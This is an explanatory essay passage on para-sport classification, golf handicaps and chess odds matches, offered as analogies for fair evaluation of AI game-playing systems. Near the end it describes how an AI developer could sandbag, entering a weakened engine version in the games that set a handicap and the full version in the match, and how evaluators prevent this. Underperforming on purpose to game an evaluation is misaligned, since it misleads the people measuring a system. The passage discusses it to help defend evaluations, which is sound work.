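The proposed solution is to convert every measure into its effect on performance. Suppose research showed that, compared with a typical T53 athlete, the first racer's weak arms add six seconds to her time over a given distance and her stronger trunk takes off four. She would be two seconds slower overall, which suggests T52. If her trunk took off six seconds, she would fit in T53. Researchers could express the stiff elbow's effect in seconds too, and add it to the others. In practice, they would estimate all these effects together with a *regression equation*,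 a formula that predicts performance from several measures at once.

AI systems pose the same problem when they are better than people in one respect and worse in another. A system might react 100 milliseconds faster than its opponent but aim less accurately, and these differences can't be added directly because one is a time and the other is a distance on the screen. Experiments could measure how much each difference changes the win rate, but adding those changes would still mislead if the two interacted, for instance if fast reactions helped only players who aim well.

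### Who can enter and who competes together

To enter a para sport, an athlete has to meet its *minimum impairment criterion*, the least severe impairment that lowers performance in the unadapted sport. An athlete who has lost one toe has an eligible type of impairment but does not qualify for para athletics, because the loss barely affects running. Losing the fingers of one hand does not qualify a sprinter either, because it makes weight training harder but has a negligible effect on the sprint itself.

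Judo shows why the entry criterion refers to the unadapted sport. Sighted fighters begin by competing for the best grip. In judo for people with vision impairment, both fighters start with a grip, so that the one with better sight does not gain a large advantage. A fighter might see too poorly to compete for a grip but have no disadvantage once both fighters have one. If officials judged her by the adapted sport, they would turn her away, even though she is at a disadvantage in ordinary judo. Mann and Ravensbergen therefore base entry on the unadapted sport and classes on the adapted one. Two fighters whose eyesight makes a difference only when competing for a grip belong in the same class.

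The rules have been slower to follow this reasoning. When Mann and Ravensbergen wrote, all sports for people with vision impairment used the same entry thresholds, taken from medical definitions of low vision. Athletes qualified if they needed letters at least ten times the normal size on an eye chart, or if their field of view had a radius of 20 degrees or less. Yet a mild loss of central vision could hinder a shooter without affecting a swimmer. Judo was still using essentially the same thresholds when the International Blind Sports Federation described research to replace them, in *IBSA Judo Classification Research* (2021). Judo also had a single class for all levels of sight, which Krabben, Ravensbergen and colleagues called highly controversial in *The Development of Evidence-Based Classification of Vision Impairment in Judo* (2019).

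The IPC similarly has classifiers ignore equipment when deciding whether an impairment is severe enough for entry, but take it into account when choosing a class. Classifiers assume athletes make the best use of whatever equipment the rules allow. A wheelchair athlete who chooses not to wear permitted strapping, and so has poorer balance, does not get an easier class.

Evaluators of AI can also separate these two decisions. They should look at the original task to decide whether an advantage matters, and at the adapted task to decide whether any further limit is needed. For example, fast reactions matter in a real-time strategy game, but if the organisers change the rules so that players take turns, with plenty of time for each turn, they do not need to slow the AI system as well.

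### Blindfolds

Classification normally determines whom athletes compete against without changing what they can do. A blindfold takes an ability away, so it is the closest parallel in disability sport to a constraint on an AI system. In goalball, a team sport for people with vision impairment, every player wears one. In swimming, only the class with the most severe vision impairment, S11, has to wear blackened goggles. Most S11 swimmers are blind, but some can perceive light, and the goggles remove any help this gives them.

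Mann and Ravensbergen argue that a sport needs only one class if everyone is blindfolded, because all the athletes then have the same vision during competition. But most people in sports for athletes with vision impairment reject blindfolding everyone as a solution for every sport. One reason is that a blindfold worsens the impairment of anyone with some sight. These athletes have trained themselves to use the vision they have, and the blindfold makes that skill useless. When Ravensbergen, Mann and a co-author consulted experts in these sports in 2016, they found that most athletes would rather compete without a blindfold, even against opponents who see better than they do.

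Blindfolds also don't remove advantages gained outside the competition. Athletes with some sight may find it easier to get to training, where they can copy other people's movements and study themselves on video. Athletes who are completely blind, on the other hand, may be better adapted to competing without sight.

*Expert Consensus to Guide the Classification of Paralympic Swimmers With Vision Impairment* (2018) reports the views of 16 athletes, coaches, administrators and scientists. Of those who felt qualified to answer, 87% thought that blackened goggles were a fair way to equalise swimmers within S11, but 93% thought that making all swimmers with vision impairment wear them would not make competition fairer. These are opinions, and nobody had yet established whether perceiving light helps an S11 swimmer. Researchers could test this by timing the same swimmers with and without the goggles.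 If the swimmers were faster without the goggles, they might belong in a different class.

The panel agreed unanimously that a swimmer born with a vision impairment is at a disadvantage against one who acquired the same impairment as an adult. Several members mentioned a leading S11 swimmer who had competed as a sighted swimmer before going blind in their mid-20s. Goggles made everyone in a race equally blind, but they did not remove this swimmer's advantage of having learned technique with sight. Being born with an impairment could be an advantage in other sports. In shooting, for example, athletes aim by the pitch of a sound, and people who have never seen well may have sharper hearing. Mann and Ravensbergen call this speculative.

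Classification does not usually compensate for such differences. It is meant to offset the effect of impairment during competition, and adjusting for training could penalise athletes who had made the most of their training. Only 57% of the swimming panel supported making an exception and taking age of onset into account for swimmers who are completely blind, short of the 75% needed for consensus.

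A program that trains with a view of the whole map and then plays a match through a single screen is like a newly blindfolded athlete. The unfamiliar view puts it at a disadvantage, as any constraint imposed only at the test can. But it may also use strategies it could only have discovered by watching the whole map, which makes it look better at playing with a restricted view than it would otherwise be. It is impossible to separate the two effects using the match result alone. Training a copy with the restricted view from the start would avoid both effects.

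### The current Code

IPC members approved the current Code in May 2024, with 81 of 83 valid votes (IPC, 2024). It took effect in January 2025 for most sports and in July 2026 for winter sports. Impairment remains the basis for classification, and the approach to minimum impairment criteria is unchanged from the 2015 Code. The revised process has four stages. Officials first check medical records for a health condition, then confirm that the athlete has an eligible impairment consistent with it. They next apply the minimum impairment criterion and finally assign a class. An athlete who doesn't meet the criterion in one sport may still qualify in another.

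The new Code also restricts methods that adjust for performance. When a class has too few athletes for a race, some federations combine classes and compensate for the expected differences between them, for example by staggering the starts. The IPC objects that these methods respond to differences in performance rather than to the effect of impairment. Federations that were already using them in May 2024 may continue, but no others may start, and the IPC intends to ban them from major competitions once it finds an alternative.

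The Code's new minimum standard, Best Practice Classification, requires federations to follow the four stages, use the best available evidence, and rely on as few assumptions as possible. Evidence-based classification remains the "gold standard" that federations should work towards. In *Paralympic health*, Winckler, Ribeito Neto and colleagues (2026) describe the current system as grounded in scientific evidence, although they note that archery and sports for athletes with vision impairment still use medical assessments. The Code requires less than their description suggests. Federations need evidence that their individual tests are accurate and reliable, but they do not yet have to prove that the athletes in each class have about the same activity limitation.

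## Studies that measure how much an impairment costs an athlete

Researchers need to measure the effect of an impairment before a sport can offset it. Mann and Ravensbergen describe three ways to do this for impaired vision. Researchers can compare athletes whose impairments differ in severity, or temporarily impair athletes who have no impairment. They can also identify the information that skilled athletes use and work out how much vision an athlete needs to pick it up. Researchers also use the first method to study physical impairments.

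### Comparing athletes with different impairments

In a *correlation* study, researchers measure impairment and performance in the same athletes and calculate how closely the two are related. Mark Connick's group did this with 32 international-standard male wheelchair racers from classes T51 to T54. The racers took six isometric strength tests of their arms and trunk, sprinted 15 metres from a standstill, and raced up to their top speed.

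All six strength measures were related to speed. *Guiding Evidence-Based Classification in Para Sporting Populations*, a systematic review by Wileman, McKay and colleagues (2024), gives correlations of 0.54 to 0.83 for the short sprint and 0.61 to 0.88 for top speed. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in speed that strength can account for, so each test accounted for between 29% and 77%. Straightening the stronger arm was the best predictor, and bending the trunk forward was the weakest.

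Connick's *Classification of strength impairments in wheelchair athletes* then looked for natural groups in the strength scores. One statistic suggested how many groups to form, and k-means clustering put racers with similar scores together. This produced four groups, the same number as the existing classes, but six of the 32 racers landed in a group that did not match their class. Average speed rose from each group to the next. In the existing system, T53 and T54 racers were about equally fast, although T54 racers have more trunk strength. That fits with the trunk test being the weakest predictor.

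The researchers grouped racers by strength and used speed only to choose the tests and check the result, as selective classification requires. *Trying to use temporal and kinematic parameters for the classification*, a study of wheelchair badminton, instead grouped players by their sprint times and how they pushed their chairs. It found three groups, although the sport has only two classes. These groups may partly reflect how well each player had trained.

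*The Relationship Between Visual Function and Performance in Para Swimming* (Fortin-Guichard, Ravensbergen and colleagues, 2022) shows how uncertain the boundaries between classes can be. The study tested elite swimmers with vision impairment, who compete in three classes, and analysed 45 who raced the 100 metres freestyle and had given their age and training history. Experts in the sport had suggested that the usual eyesight tests missed important abilities, so the researchers measured six: visual acuity (sharpness of vision), contrast sensitivity, sensitivity to bright light, depth perception, motion perception and visual search. They compared the results with race times, adjusting for sex and hours of training.

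Of the six measures, acuity predicted race times best, but the correlation was only 0.40, and adding the other five did not help separate faster from slower swimmers. Researchers measure acuity in *logMAR*, a scale on which zero is roughly normal and each additional point means letters must be ten times larger. A *decision tree*, a method for finding the cut-off that best separates high scores from low ones, divided the swimmers once, at 3.5 logMAR. The 34 swimmers on the better side could at least tell black from white. The other 11 could perceive only light or nothing, and were clearly slower. Among the 34, acuity had almost no relation to race time, which suggested that the sport needed two classes instead of three.

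Fortin-Guichard and colleagues tested how much this result depended on the particular swimmers by drawing 10,000 new samples at random from their data, so that some swimmers appeared more than once and others not at all. About 45% of these samples produced no division, which would put every swimmer in the same class. In most of the rest, the first division fell between 2.1 and 3.5 logMAR. The data fit two classes better than three, but they do not establish how many classes there should be or where the boundary should lie.

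The existing rules also influenced the result. Swimmers in the most impaired class race in blackened goggles, so their slower times could reflect the goggles as well as their impairment. Mann and Ravensbergen also note that athletes whose impairment puts them at a serious disadvantage within their class may give up or fail to qualify. The ones who remain may be unusually talented, which would make the impairment's effect on performance look smaller than it is.

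Correlation studies have the advantage of testing people with real medical conditions, who have had years to adapt, in their own sport. But athletes differ in many ways besides impairment, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. Comparing existing AI systems to find out how much fast reactions help would raise the same problem, because the faster systems might also be newer and better trained.

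### Impairing athletes who have none

*Simulation* avoids this problem by testing the same person with and without an impairment. *The Level of Vision Necessary for Competitive Performance in Rifle Shooting* (Allen, Latham and colleagues, 2016) tested 19 sighted shooters who competed internationally. The shooters fired an air rifle at a target ten metres away, first with their normal vision and then through glasses fitted with one to six light-scattering filters. They took three shots in each condition. Allen and colleagues counted a score as below normal if it was less than 87% of the shooter's usual average, because a shooter would rarely score that low by chance.

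Shooters' performance barely changed with mild visual impairment but fell steeply once the impairment became moderate, so a researcher who had used only the lightest filter might have concluded that shooters hardly need good eyesight.

To turn the curve into an entry rule, Allen and colleagues compared possible cut-offs by their *sensitivity*, the share of below-normal scores they caught, and their *specificity*, the share of normal scores they correctly left out. If both matter equally, the best cut-off for acuity was 0.53 logMAR, which means needing letters about 3.4 times the normal size. Sensitivity and specificity averaged 89% at that cut-off. The sport's existing cut-off of 1.0 logMAR had perfect specificity but a sensitivity of only 44%, so it missed more than half of the below-normal scores. A cut-off of 0.03 logMAR would have caught them all but also let in many people with nearly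 normal sight whose scores were still normal.

The curve cannot show which of these mistakes is worse. Allen and colleagues leave that decision to the sport's governing body, which has to weigh excluding people with a real disadvantage against admitting people without one. Anyone who sets a speed limit for an AI system faces a similar choice about whether to err on the lenient or the strict side.

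Because the filters reduced both acuity and *contrast sensitivity* (the ability to distinguish an object from a background of similar brightness), the study also could not show which loss mattered. Allen, Ravensbergen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrast Sensitivity Is a Significant Predictor of Performance in Rifle Shooting*, therefore added lenses that blurred the target with less effect on contrast. They combined the original 19 shooters with eight new ones. Contrast sensitivity predicted performance better than acuity did. Used alone, it correctly sorted 80% to 84% of the scores that the researchers had set aside for checking, and adding acuity did not improve on this.

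This was a surprise, because the target is printed in high contrast. But shooters focus on the sight at the end of the barrel, which leaves the target out of focus and lowers its contrast. Constraints on AI systems can also change two things at once. For example, confining a game-playing program to one screen hides part of the map and makes the program use actions to move its view. Researchers would need a second constraint, such as a restricted view that moves automatically, to separate the two effects.

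Simulation suits questions about who can enter a sport, because those depend on the unadapted version, which sighted athletes already play. It is less useful for deciding how many classes there should be, because sighted athletes have no practice in the adapted version. For adapted shooting, in which competitors aim by sound, Allen, Latham and colleagues therefore returned to correlation in *Rifle Shooting for Athletes With Vision Impairment* (2019). They tested 25 competitors with vision impairment, 11 of whom could perceive light at most, and found no significant relationship between eyesight and score. One shooter who could not perceive light had the second-highest score in the event where competitors rest the rifle on a table. The researchers concluded that a single class was enough, although a study of 25 people could have missed a small advantage from better eyesight.

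### Time to adapt

People get better at coping with an impairment, so a test soon after it begins overstates its lasting effect on performance. According to Mann and Ravensbergen, simulation studies generally give athletes only 5 to 15 minutes to get used to the simulated impairment. Some of any drop in their performance may therefore come from unfamiliarity and would disappear with practice. An entry rule based on these results could admit people whose impairment would not hold them back for long.

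The 2018 shooting study gave its participants even less time to adjust. They warmed up for five minutes with normal vision and had no practice shots after each change of lenses. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made impairments look slightly more harmful than they are. They suggest that, where the evidence supports a range of cut-offs, the sport should choose one towards the more severe end.

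An AI agent has the same problem if researchers limit it at test time without retraining it. Suppose an agent wins 80% of its games, but only 40% when researchers delay its actions by 300 milliseconds. They then train it with the delay, and it wins 65%, recovering 25 of the 40 percentage points it first lost. The researchers should also give a second copy of the agent the same amount of extra training without the delay. If that copy improves too, some of the 25 points may come from the extra training itself rather than from adapting to the delay.

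This bias can only exaggerate how much an agent depends on the advantage, so an agent that keeps winning under an unfamiliar limit probably does not depend on it. If the agent starts losing, researchers should retrain it under the limit before concluding that the advantage explained its wins.

Simulation can also underestimate how much an impairment reduces performance over a lifetime, because a sighted shooter keeps the technique she learned with good eyesight. Some athletes with vision impairment object to simulation for this reason and would prefer rules based on people like themselves. Their objection is weaker as long as classification offsets only the effect of impairment during competition.

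### Finding the information that skilled athletes use

The third model, *component analysis*, starts from the task instead of the impairment. For example, swimmers probably time their turns by looking at the T-shaped mark on the pool floor near the wall. Researchers can move the T and see whether swimmers turn earlier or later. If they do, they are using the T, and the point at which they respond indicates how far away they must be able to see it. From that, researchers can work out how poor a swimmer's eyesight has to be before it interferes with the turn.

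Unlike a correlation, this method explains why an impairment affects performance, not only that it does. It could also lead to better tests for classifiers to use. Mann and Ravensbergen suggest that asking swimmers which way a similar T is pointing might replace separate tests of acuity, contrast and colour. But the method assumes that athletes with and without impairments use the same information. A swimmer who cannot see the T may count strokes instead, and the analysis would then overstate how much she needs to see it.

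Researchers could study an AI player in much the same way. If they suspect that a program benefits from exact readings of its opponent's health, they could alter those readings slightly and see whether its decisions change. If its decisions stay the same across a wide range of situations, removing the readings is unlikely to make the contest more informative.

### One mechanical difference or a net advantage

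The studies so far measure what an impairment takes away, but in disputes about running blades, sports officials have had to decide whether equipment gives back more than an athlete lost. The blades are carbon-fibre springs that replace the lower leg. According to *How Can Biomechanics Improve Physical Preparation and Performance in Paralympic Athletes?*, a blade returns up to 95% of the energy stored in it, while a biological leg returns more than 100% because its muscles add energy. The blade's lower return is not necessarily a disadvantage, because the muscles use up the runner's energy to do this. Unlike a biological leg, a blade cannot adjust its stiffness during a race. None of these differences alone shows whether the runner is better off overall.

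In January 2008 the international athletics federation, now called World Athletics, barred the South African sprinter Oscar Pistorius, who ran on two blades, from its competitions. In its tests, he had used about 25% less energy than able-bodied sprinters at the same speed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban that May because the tests could not show a net advantage across a whole race. They had measured him running in a straight line once he was up to speed and had left out the start, where he was slower. Pistorius ran the 400 metres at the 2012 Olympics.

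The American sprinter Blake Leeper, who also runs on two blades, underwent more thorough tests. In June 2018 he ran 400 metres in 44.42 seconds, faster than the qualifying time later set for the Tokyo Olympics. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/A/6807 Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations* (2020) describes five days of tests that researchers in Colorado carried out that August. They measured his acceleration from starting blocks, his top speed, his running on bends, his oxygen use and how long he could hold a fast pace. Some comparison groups were tiny, and the one for the endurance test included only three competitive non-amputee sprinters and Pistorius.

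World Athletics rejected Leeper's application in February 2020. Its rules allowed a mechanical aid only if the athlete could show that it gave no overall competitive advantage. On appeal, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) decided that World Athletics had to prove the advantage instead, but ruled that it had done so, the Sports Integrity Initiative reported. The court concluded that the blades let Leeper run several inches taller than he could have been with intact legs, which gave him an overall advantage over 400 metres. He applied again with shorter blades, which reduced his standing height from 189.2 to 185.42 cm. World Athletics refused those too, and the court upheld the decision (*CAS Media Release 7930*).

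After the rulings, Beck and colleagues (2022) published measurements from the Colorado tests in *Sprinting with prosthetic versus biological legs*. They concluded that nobody could say unequivocally that the blades were an advantage, because no runner with two such blades had outperformed non-amputees on any measure of 400-metre performance. Weyand, Brooks and colleagues (2022) replied in *Artificially long legs directly enhance long sprint running performance* that, by this standard, blades would count as an advantage only if an amputee outran the fastest non-amputee in history. They argued that the length of the blades directly increased the runner's speed.

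Connick, Beckman and Tweedy (2023), in *Sprinting with bilateral transtibial running-specific prostheses versus biological limbs*, criticised Beck and colleagues' evidence as a case study of one runner without an experimental control, and accused them of leaving out several analyses. The largest disadvantage in the data was that the runner took 40% longer to cover the first 20 metres. Connick and colleagues considered that analysis incomplete because it followed the other sprinters to 98% of their top speed but stopped at about 80% of his.

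Part of this disagreement is about what to compare Leeper with. Beck and colleagues compared him with other runners, while the court compared him with how he would run on biological legs. The court's comparison fits the idea of an advantage better. If a man would finish a race in 46 seconds with biological legs and finishes in 45 with blades, the blades have helped him, even if many other runners are faster. But nobody can time Leeper on biological legs, so the court relied on an estimate of how tall he would be with them and had to infer the effect on his speed.

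Researchers can often train one copy of an AI system with a suspected advantage and another without it, a comparison that was impossible for Leeper. They still have to decide whether the net effect is what they need to know. Suppose a program aims perfectly but reacts slowly, and the two differences cancel out over a season of matches. Tournament organisers might be satisfied that it has no net advantage. But its perfect aim could still account for most of its wins, which would then be poor evidence of good planning.

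### How reliable the measures are

All of these methods depend on tests that give similar results when repeated. Classifiers have traditionally judged strength by pushing against a limb and grading the resistance, a method Wileman and colleagues consider unreliable. The grades also show only that one athlete is stronger than another, not by how much. *Association between upper-limb isometric strength and handcycling performance in elite athletes* found that force measured with instruments accounted for 80% to 81% of the variation in sprint power, compared with 38% to 40% for manual grades.

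An unreliable test makes an impairment look less important than it is, because random error weakens correlations. Under the standard formula, the correlation that researchers observe equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of impairment measure × reliability of performance measure)

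Reliability runs from zero, for pure noise, to one, for perfect consistency. If the true correlation between strength and performance is 0.80 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.90, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.63. Strength will seem to account for 40% of the variation in performance when it accounts for 64%.

Wileman and colleagues found 51 studies of impairment or activity limitation in para athletes, published up to the end of 2023. Of the 13 that examined strength, only three tested the reliability of their measures. The results were good but limited. Hogarth and colleagues studied 72 people and found reliability between 0.85 and 0.97, but checked it only in the 30 participants without disabilities. Another study found reliability above 0.90 for wheelchair athletes pushing against a fixed device, but it repeated the test within a single session,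 so the result is only weak evidence that an athlete would score the same on another day.

Even a reliable test can misclassify an athlete whose strength is near a class boundary. The typical measurement error in Hogarth and colleagues' study was between 8.6 and 17.4 newtons, depending on the test. Suppose a boundary lay at 200 newtons and an athlete's true strength was 205. With an error of 17.4 newtons, the test would put her on the wrong side almost 40% of the time. Averaging four independent tests would halve the error and reduce that chance to about 28%.

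Wileman and colleagues call for researchers to repeat the physical tests with para athletes, and to study how training, fatigue and deliberate underperformance affect the scores. In *Technology has helped para-athletes compete for decades*, Cairney, Beckman and Tweedy describe a system they are developing to classify athletes from videos of their movements. They expect it to detect changes over time that people would miss, but acknowledge that it cannot fully prevent athletes from deliberately underperforming.

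## Handicaps that equalise results in golf, racing and chess

Unlike the classes in disability sport, a handicap offsets the whole difference in results, including the part due to skill. It is therefore a poor way to find out who is better, but it can measure how far apart two players are when one of them would otherwise always win. If a chess program beats a grandmaster 20–0, the score shows only that the gap is large. If the program starts each game without one of its knights and the match ends 10–10, its advantage is worth about a knight.

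### How a golf handicap works

In 2020 the World Handicap System replaced six earlier golf systems. The United States Golf Association (USGA) governs it jointly with the R&A, golf's other main governing body. As the USGA's *World Handicap System FAQs* explains, the calculation begins by converting each round into a *Score Differential*, which allows for the difficulty of the course:

Score Differential = (113 / Slope Rating) × (Adjusted Gross Score − Course Rating − PCC)

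The Adjusted Gross Score is the number of strokes the golfer took, with a limit on how much any one hole can add. The Course Rating is roughly what an expert amateur would score. The Slope Rating reflects how much harder the course is for an ordinary golfer than for the expert, and 113 is the standard value. PCC corrects for the day's weather and course conditions.

Suppose a golfer takes 80 strokes on a hard course with a Course Rating of 73 and a Slope Rating of 135, on a day that needs no correction for playing conditions. Her differential is (113/135) × (80 − 73), or 5.9. On an easier course, with a Course Rating of 69 and a Slope Rating of 113, she takes 77, for a differential of 8.0. The round of 80 was the better performance because its differential is lower.

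Her *Handicap Index* is the average of the best 8 differentials from her last 20 rounds. If those eight add up to 80, her index is 10.0. A second formula converts the index into strokes for a particular course:

Course Handicap = Handicap Index × (Slope Rating / 113) + (Course Rating − par)

If par on the hard course is 72, she receives 10.0 × (135/113) + 1, which rounds to 13 strokes. A round of 86 then counts as 73, so she beats an opponent with a handicap of 3 who goes round in 77.

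Because the index leaves out her 12 worst rounds, it describes how she plays on a good day. Bingham and Swartz give two reasons in *Equitable Handicapping in Golf* for using only the best rounds, as the older American system also did. Golfers who are playing badly tend to lose concentration, so their worst scores are a poor measure of their ability. The rule also discourages *sandbagging*, or playing badly on purpose to get a larger handicap.

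### Whether golf handicaps equalise chances

Most early studies found that the better golfer still had an advantage under handicapping. Bingham and Swartz cite a 1977 study by Francis Scheid, who simulated matches from 1,000 scores at a Massachusetts club. When two players' handicaps differed by more than three strokes, the better one won over 60% of the time, and up to 85% in some pairings.

The old American handicap formula deliberately gave better players some advantage. It multiplied the average by 0.96, which took more strokes away from weak players than from strong ones. Knuth (2008) explained that this "bonus for excellence" should let the better player win 53% of matches when the handicaps are one stroke apart and 60% when they are six apart. In *Have You Been Playing Match Play Incorrectly?*, Chan and Puterman (2016) simulated over 70,000 matches from 392 rounds at a Vancouver club.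 The player with the lower handicap won 53.1% of them, and still had a significant advantage after Chan and Puterman compensated for the bonus, so the bonus was only part of the cause. The figure fell to about 50% when both players used their full handicaps and the weaker one received an extra half stroke.

Bingham and Swartz found the opposite bias when both golfers play well. They took 20 rounds from each of 49 men at a club in British Columbia and matched the players' best two rounds against each other, after subtracting handicaps. The weaker golfer won or tied 65.6% of these simulated matches, because weaker golfers are less consistent and their best rounds are further below their average. In a model with typical values, the better golfer averages one stroke less than his opponent after handicaps. But he wins only 39% of the time when both play at least one standard deviation better than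 their own average, and only 10% when both play at least two better.

The current system shows the same pattern. According to the USGA's *Score Frequency/Probability Table*, a golfer with an index between 15 and 19.9 beats it by at least two strokes about once in 12 rounds. A golfer with an index below zero, which is better than the expert standard, does so about once in 23 rounds.

Whether handicaps are fair therefore depends on what they are supposed to equalise. Golf Australia (2016) found a slight bias towards high handicappers in winning competitions, but the reverse on another measure. It warned that helping low-handicap men to win more often would give them a severe advantage in finishing among the places. The present system has a looser aim than equal chances of winning. Official guidance quoted in National Club Golfer's *What does 'equity' mean in the World Handicap System?* says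 that each range of handicaps should be proportionately represented in the top 10% of a field.

Average scores in golf have moved closer together under the World Handicap System. Golf Monthly's *Data Reveals World Handicap System Is Levelling Playing Field* compared British competition results from before and after the change. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring categories of golfer fell from almost 13 points to about two. Low handicappers complained that they won less often, and National Club Golfer's *Do higher-handicaps have an edge?* reports that roughly half of Irish clubs altered their handicap allowances in 2025.

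Comparisons with AI have the same ambiguity. A person and an AI system can have equal average scores while one is far more erratic. If evaluators give each side ten attempts and count only the best, the erratic side will score higher. They need to decide whether they are comparing typical or best attempts before they call the two sides equal.

### Weights and time factors

Horse racing handicaps horses by weight. In a British handicap race, an official rates each horse in pounds from its past results, and a horse rated 90 carries ten pounds more than one rated 80. With perfect ratings, every horse would have the same chance of winning. But the effect of a pound depends on the distance. As a rule of thumb, handicappers treat a winning margin of one horse's length as worth about three pounds over five furlongs but only one pound over two miles.

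Para skiing combines a handicap with classification by impairment. Classifiers assign each skier to a class, but there are too few skiers to give every class its own medals, so the classes race in three larger groups: sitting, standing and vision-impaired. Within each group, the organisers multiply a skier's time by a factor for her class. If a skier with a factor of 0.90 finishes in 60 seconds, her official time is 54 seconds, which beats a less impaired skier with a factor of 1.00 who finishes in 55. In some cross-country events, the organisers stagger the starts instead, so the first skier across the line wins.

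The governing body works out these factors largely from past race results, so they partly reflect skill, even though they are meant to offset impairment. An exceptional champion's results can make the factor stricter for everyone in her class, including skiers who are no faster than before. A factor that is fair on one course can also be unfair on another, because skiers who push themselves along with their arms may lose more time on a long climb than on the flat. Disputes over factors are hard to settle, because a class that keeps losing may have a bad factor or just slower skiers.

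### Handicap stones in Go

In the board game Go, the weaker player starts with one or more extra stones on the board. It is hard to measure how much each stone helps, because players use large handicaps when they are badly mismatched. Comparing the results of two-stone and five-stone games therefore also compares different pairs of players.

In *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game*, Mori (2016) used the ranking system to separate the effect of a handicap from the difference in strength between players. Strength varies continuously, but handicaps depend on ranks, which go up in steps. Two players just above and just below a rank boundary are almost equally strong, yet receive different handicaps against the same opponent. Any sudden change in results at the boundary is therefore likely to come from the handicap. Mori estimated that one more level of handicap typically changes the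 chance of winning by about 30 percentage points, although the effect varies with the number of stones already given.

Evaluators can measure the value of a handicap for an AI system more directly by assigning handicaps at random to the same group of opponents.

### Odds matches between engines and grandmasters

In chess, the stronger player can give *piece odds* by starting without a piece, or *time odds* by taking less time on the clock. Chess engines are now so much stronger than people that matches without odds are no longer competitive. Many recent odds matches have involved Leela Chess Zero, an engine that chooses moves with a neural network. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs special versions of it on his home computers to play odds games on the website Lichess.

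The results depend heavily on how long the human has to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an 18-game match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in which Leela started each game without a knight. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move, and Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Grandmaster Awonder Liang then played 14 games at the same odds, winning one, drawing seven and losing six. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), all six losses came in the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds per move. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin did better in January 2025 in an eight-game match at classical speed, where games can last for hours. He led 4–3 before the last game, according to a post by Kaufman quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

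Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, tried several handicaps. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that he drew a match at one of the fastest speeds when Leela played without its queen. At three minutes plus two seconds, he lost 14–2 when Leela had no knight and 9.5–4.5 when it had no rook. The formula behind Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, converts such scores into a rating gap:

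rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(winner's points / loser's points)

The results imply a gap of 338 points when Leela played without a knight and 130 when it played without a rook. Removing a rook instead of a knight was therefore worth roughly 200 points to Nakamura at that speed. This estimate is crude because the matches had only 16 and 14 games and Leela ran on faster hardware in the later one.

The largest test at classical speed took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela played without a rook against opponents ranging from strong club players to an international master, the title below grandmaster. Leela also gave time odds, moving at blitz speed while its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, that score corresponds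 to a rating of 2321. In earlier blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players, with the same rook missing, Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2909.

Kaufman attributes the difference of about 600 points to the time control. The comparison is rough, because the opponents differed and many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably underrated. He estimates that at this classical speed, a player rated about 2400 would break even with Leela when it starts without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 would break even when it starts without a knight.

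Even one extra second per move can affect the results of a handicap match. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against the strongest entrants, most of whom had three minutes for the whole game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. A human win took more than 70 moves on average, so this added over a minute to the original three. Leela's performance was more than 100 rating points lower at the slower setting, though some of the drop may reflect the practice its opponents had already had. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. He said that playing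 many earlier games against the version without a queen had helped.

The engine can adapt to a handicap too. Leela's developers credit much of its improvement when playing without a knight to a network trained for odds games. Kaufman explains that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges, because having eight pieces against nine is better than having four against five. An odds match therefore partly tests skill at playing from behind, which a much stronger player seldom needs in an ordinary game. Developers can help their engine overcome a larger handicap without making it stronger from the normal starting position.

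### What an even score measures

Suppose an engine that starts without a knight scores 50% over many classical games against a grandmaster. That version of the engine then has an advantage worth about a knight over that grandmaster at that time control. The result does not show where the advantage comes from. One engine's advantage might come from calculating further ahead and another's from never getting tired, and both could score 50% with the same handicap.

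Handicaps that target a particular resource have the same limitation. If a person draws level with an engine when she gets ten times as long to think, that doesn't prove the engine was winning through speed. She can also use the extra time to make up for poor judgement, by checking moves that a better player would dismiss at a glance. The time odds measure how much extra thinking time she needs to break even, but they don't explain why she needs it.

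An estimate in knights or minutes also does not transfer to other opponents or time controls. A missing knight matters little between beginners, who often lose pieces by accident, while a grandmaster with enough time can often win with an extra knight. The size of a handicap can also differ from the textbook value of the missing piece. Textbooks usually value a knight at three pawns and a rook at five, but Kaufman estimates that starting without a knight is a handicap of about three pawns, and starting without a rook about four. A useful report of an odds match therefore gives the handicap, the opponent's rating and the time control.

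Finally, a handicap based on past results rewards players for making those results worse. Golf limits this in several ways. Once a golfer's average rises more than three strokes above her lowest index of the past year, only half of any further increase counts, and her index cannot rise more than five strokes above that low. In the USGA's example, a golfer with a low of 10.0 and a recent average of 13.4 gets an index of 13.2. A round at least seven strokes better than her index lowers the index by an extra stroke, and one at least ten strokes better lowers it by an extra two.

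Odds matches can create the same incentive. Liang could ask for a different time limit after every two games, based on the results, and in Jerusalem most players who won in the first round faced a smaller handicap in the second. The Jerusalem organisers paid prize money for wins and draws, so people had a reason to try in every game. An AI developer could sandbag more easily than a golfer, by entering a weakened version in the games that set the handicap and the full version in the match. Evaluators can prevent this by specifying the version and hardware before the first game and allowing no changes afterwards.

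## Experiments that limit the speed, precision or sight of AI players

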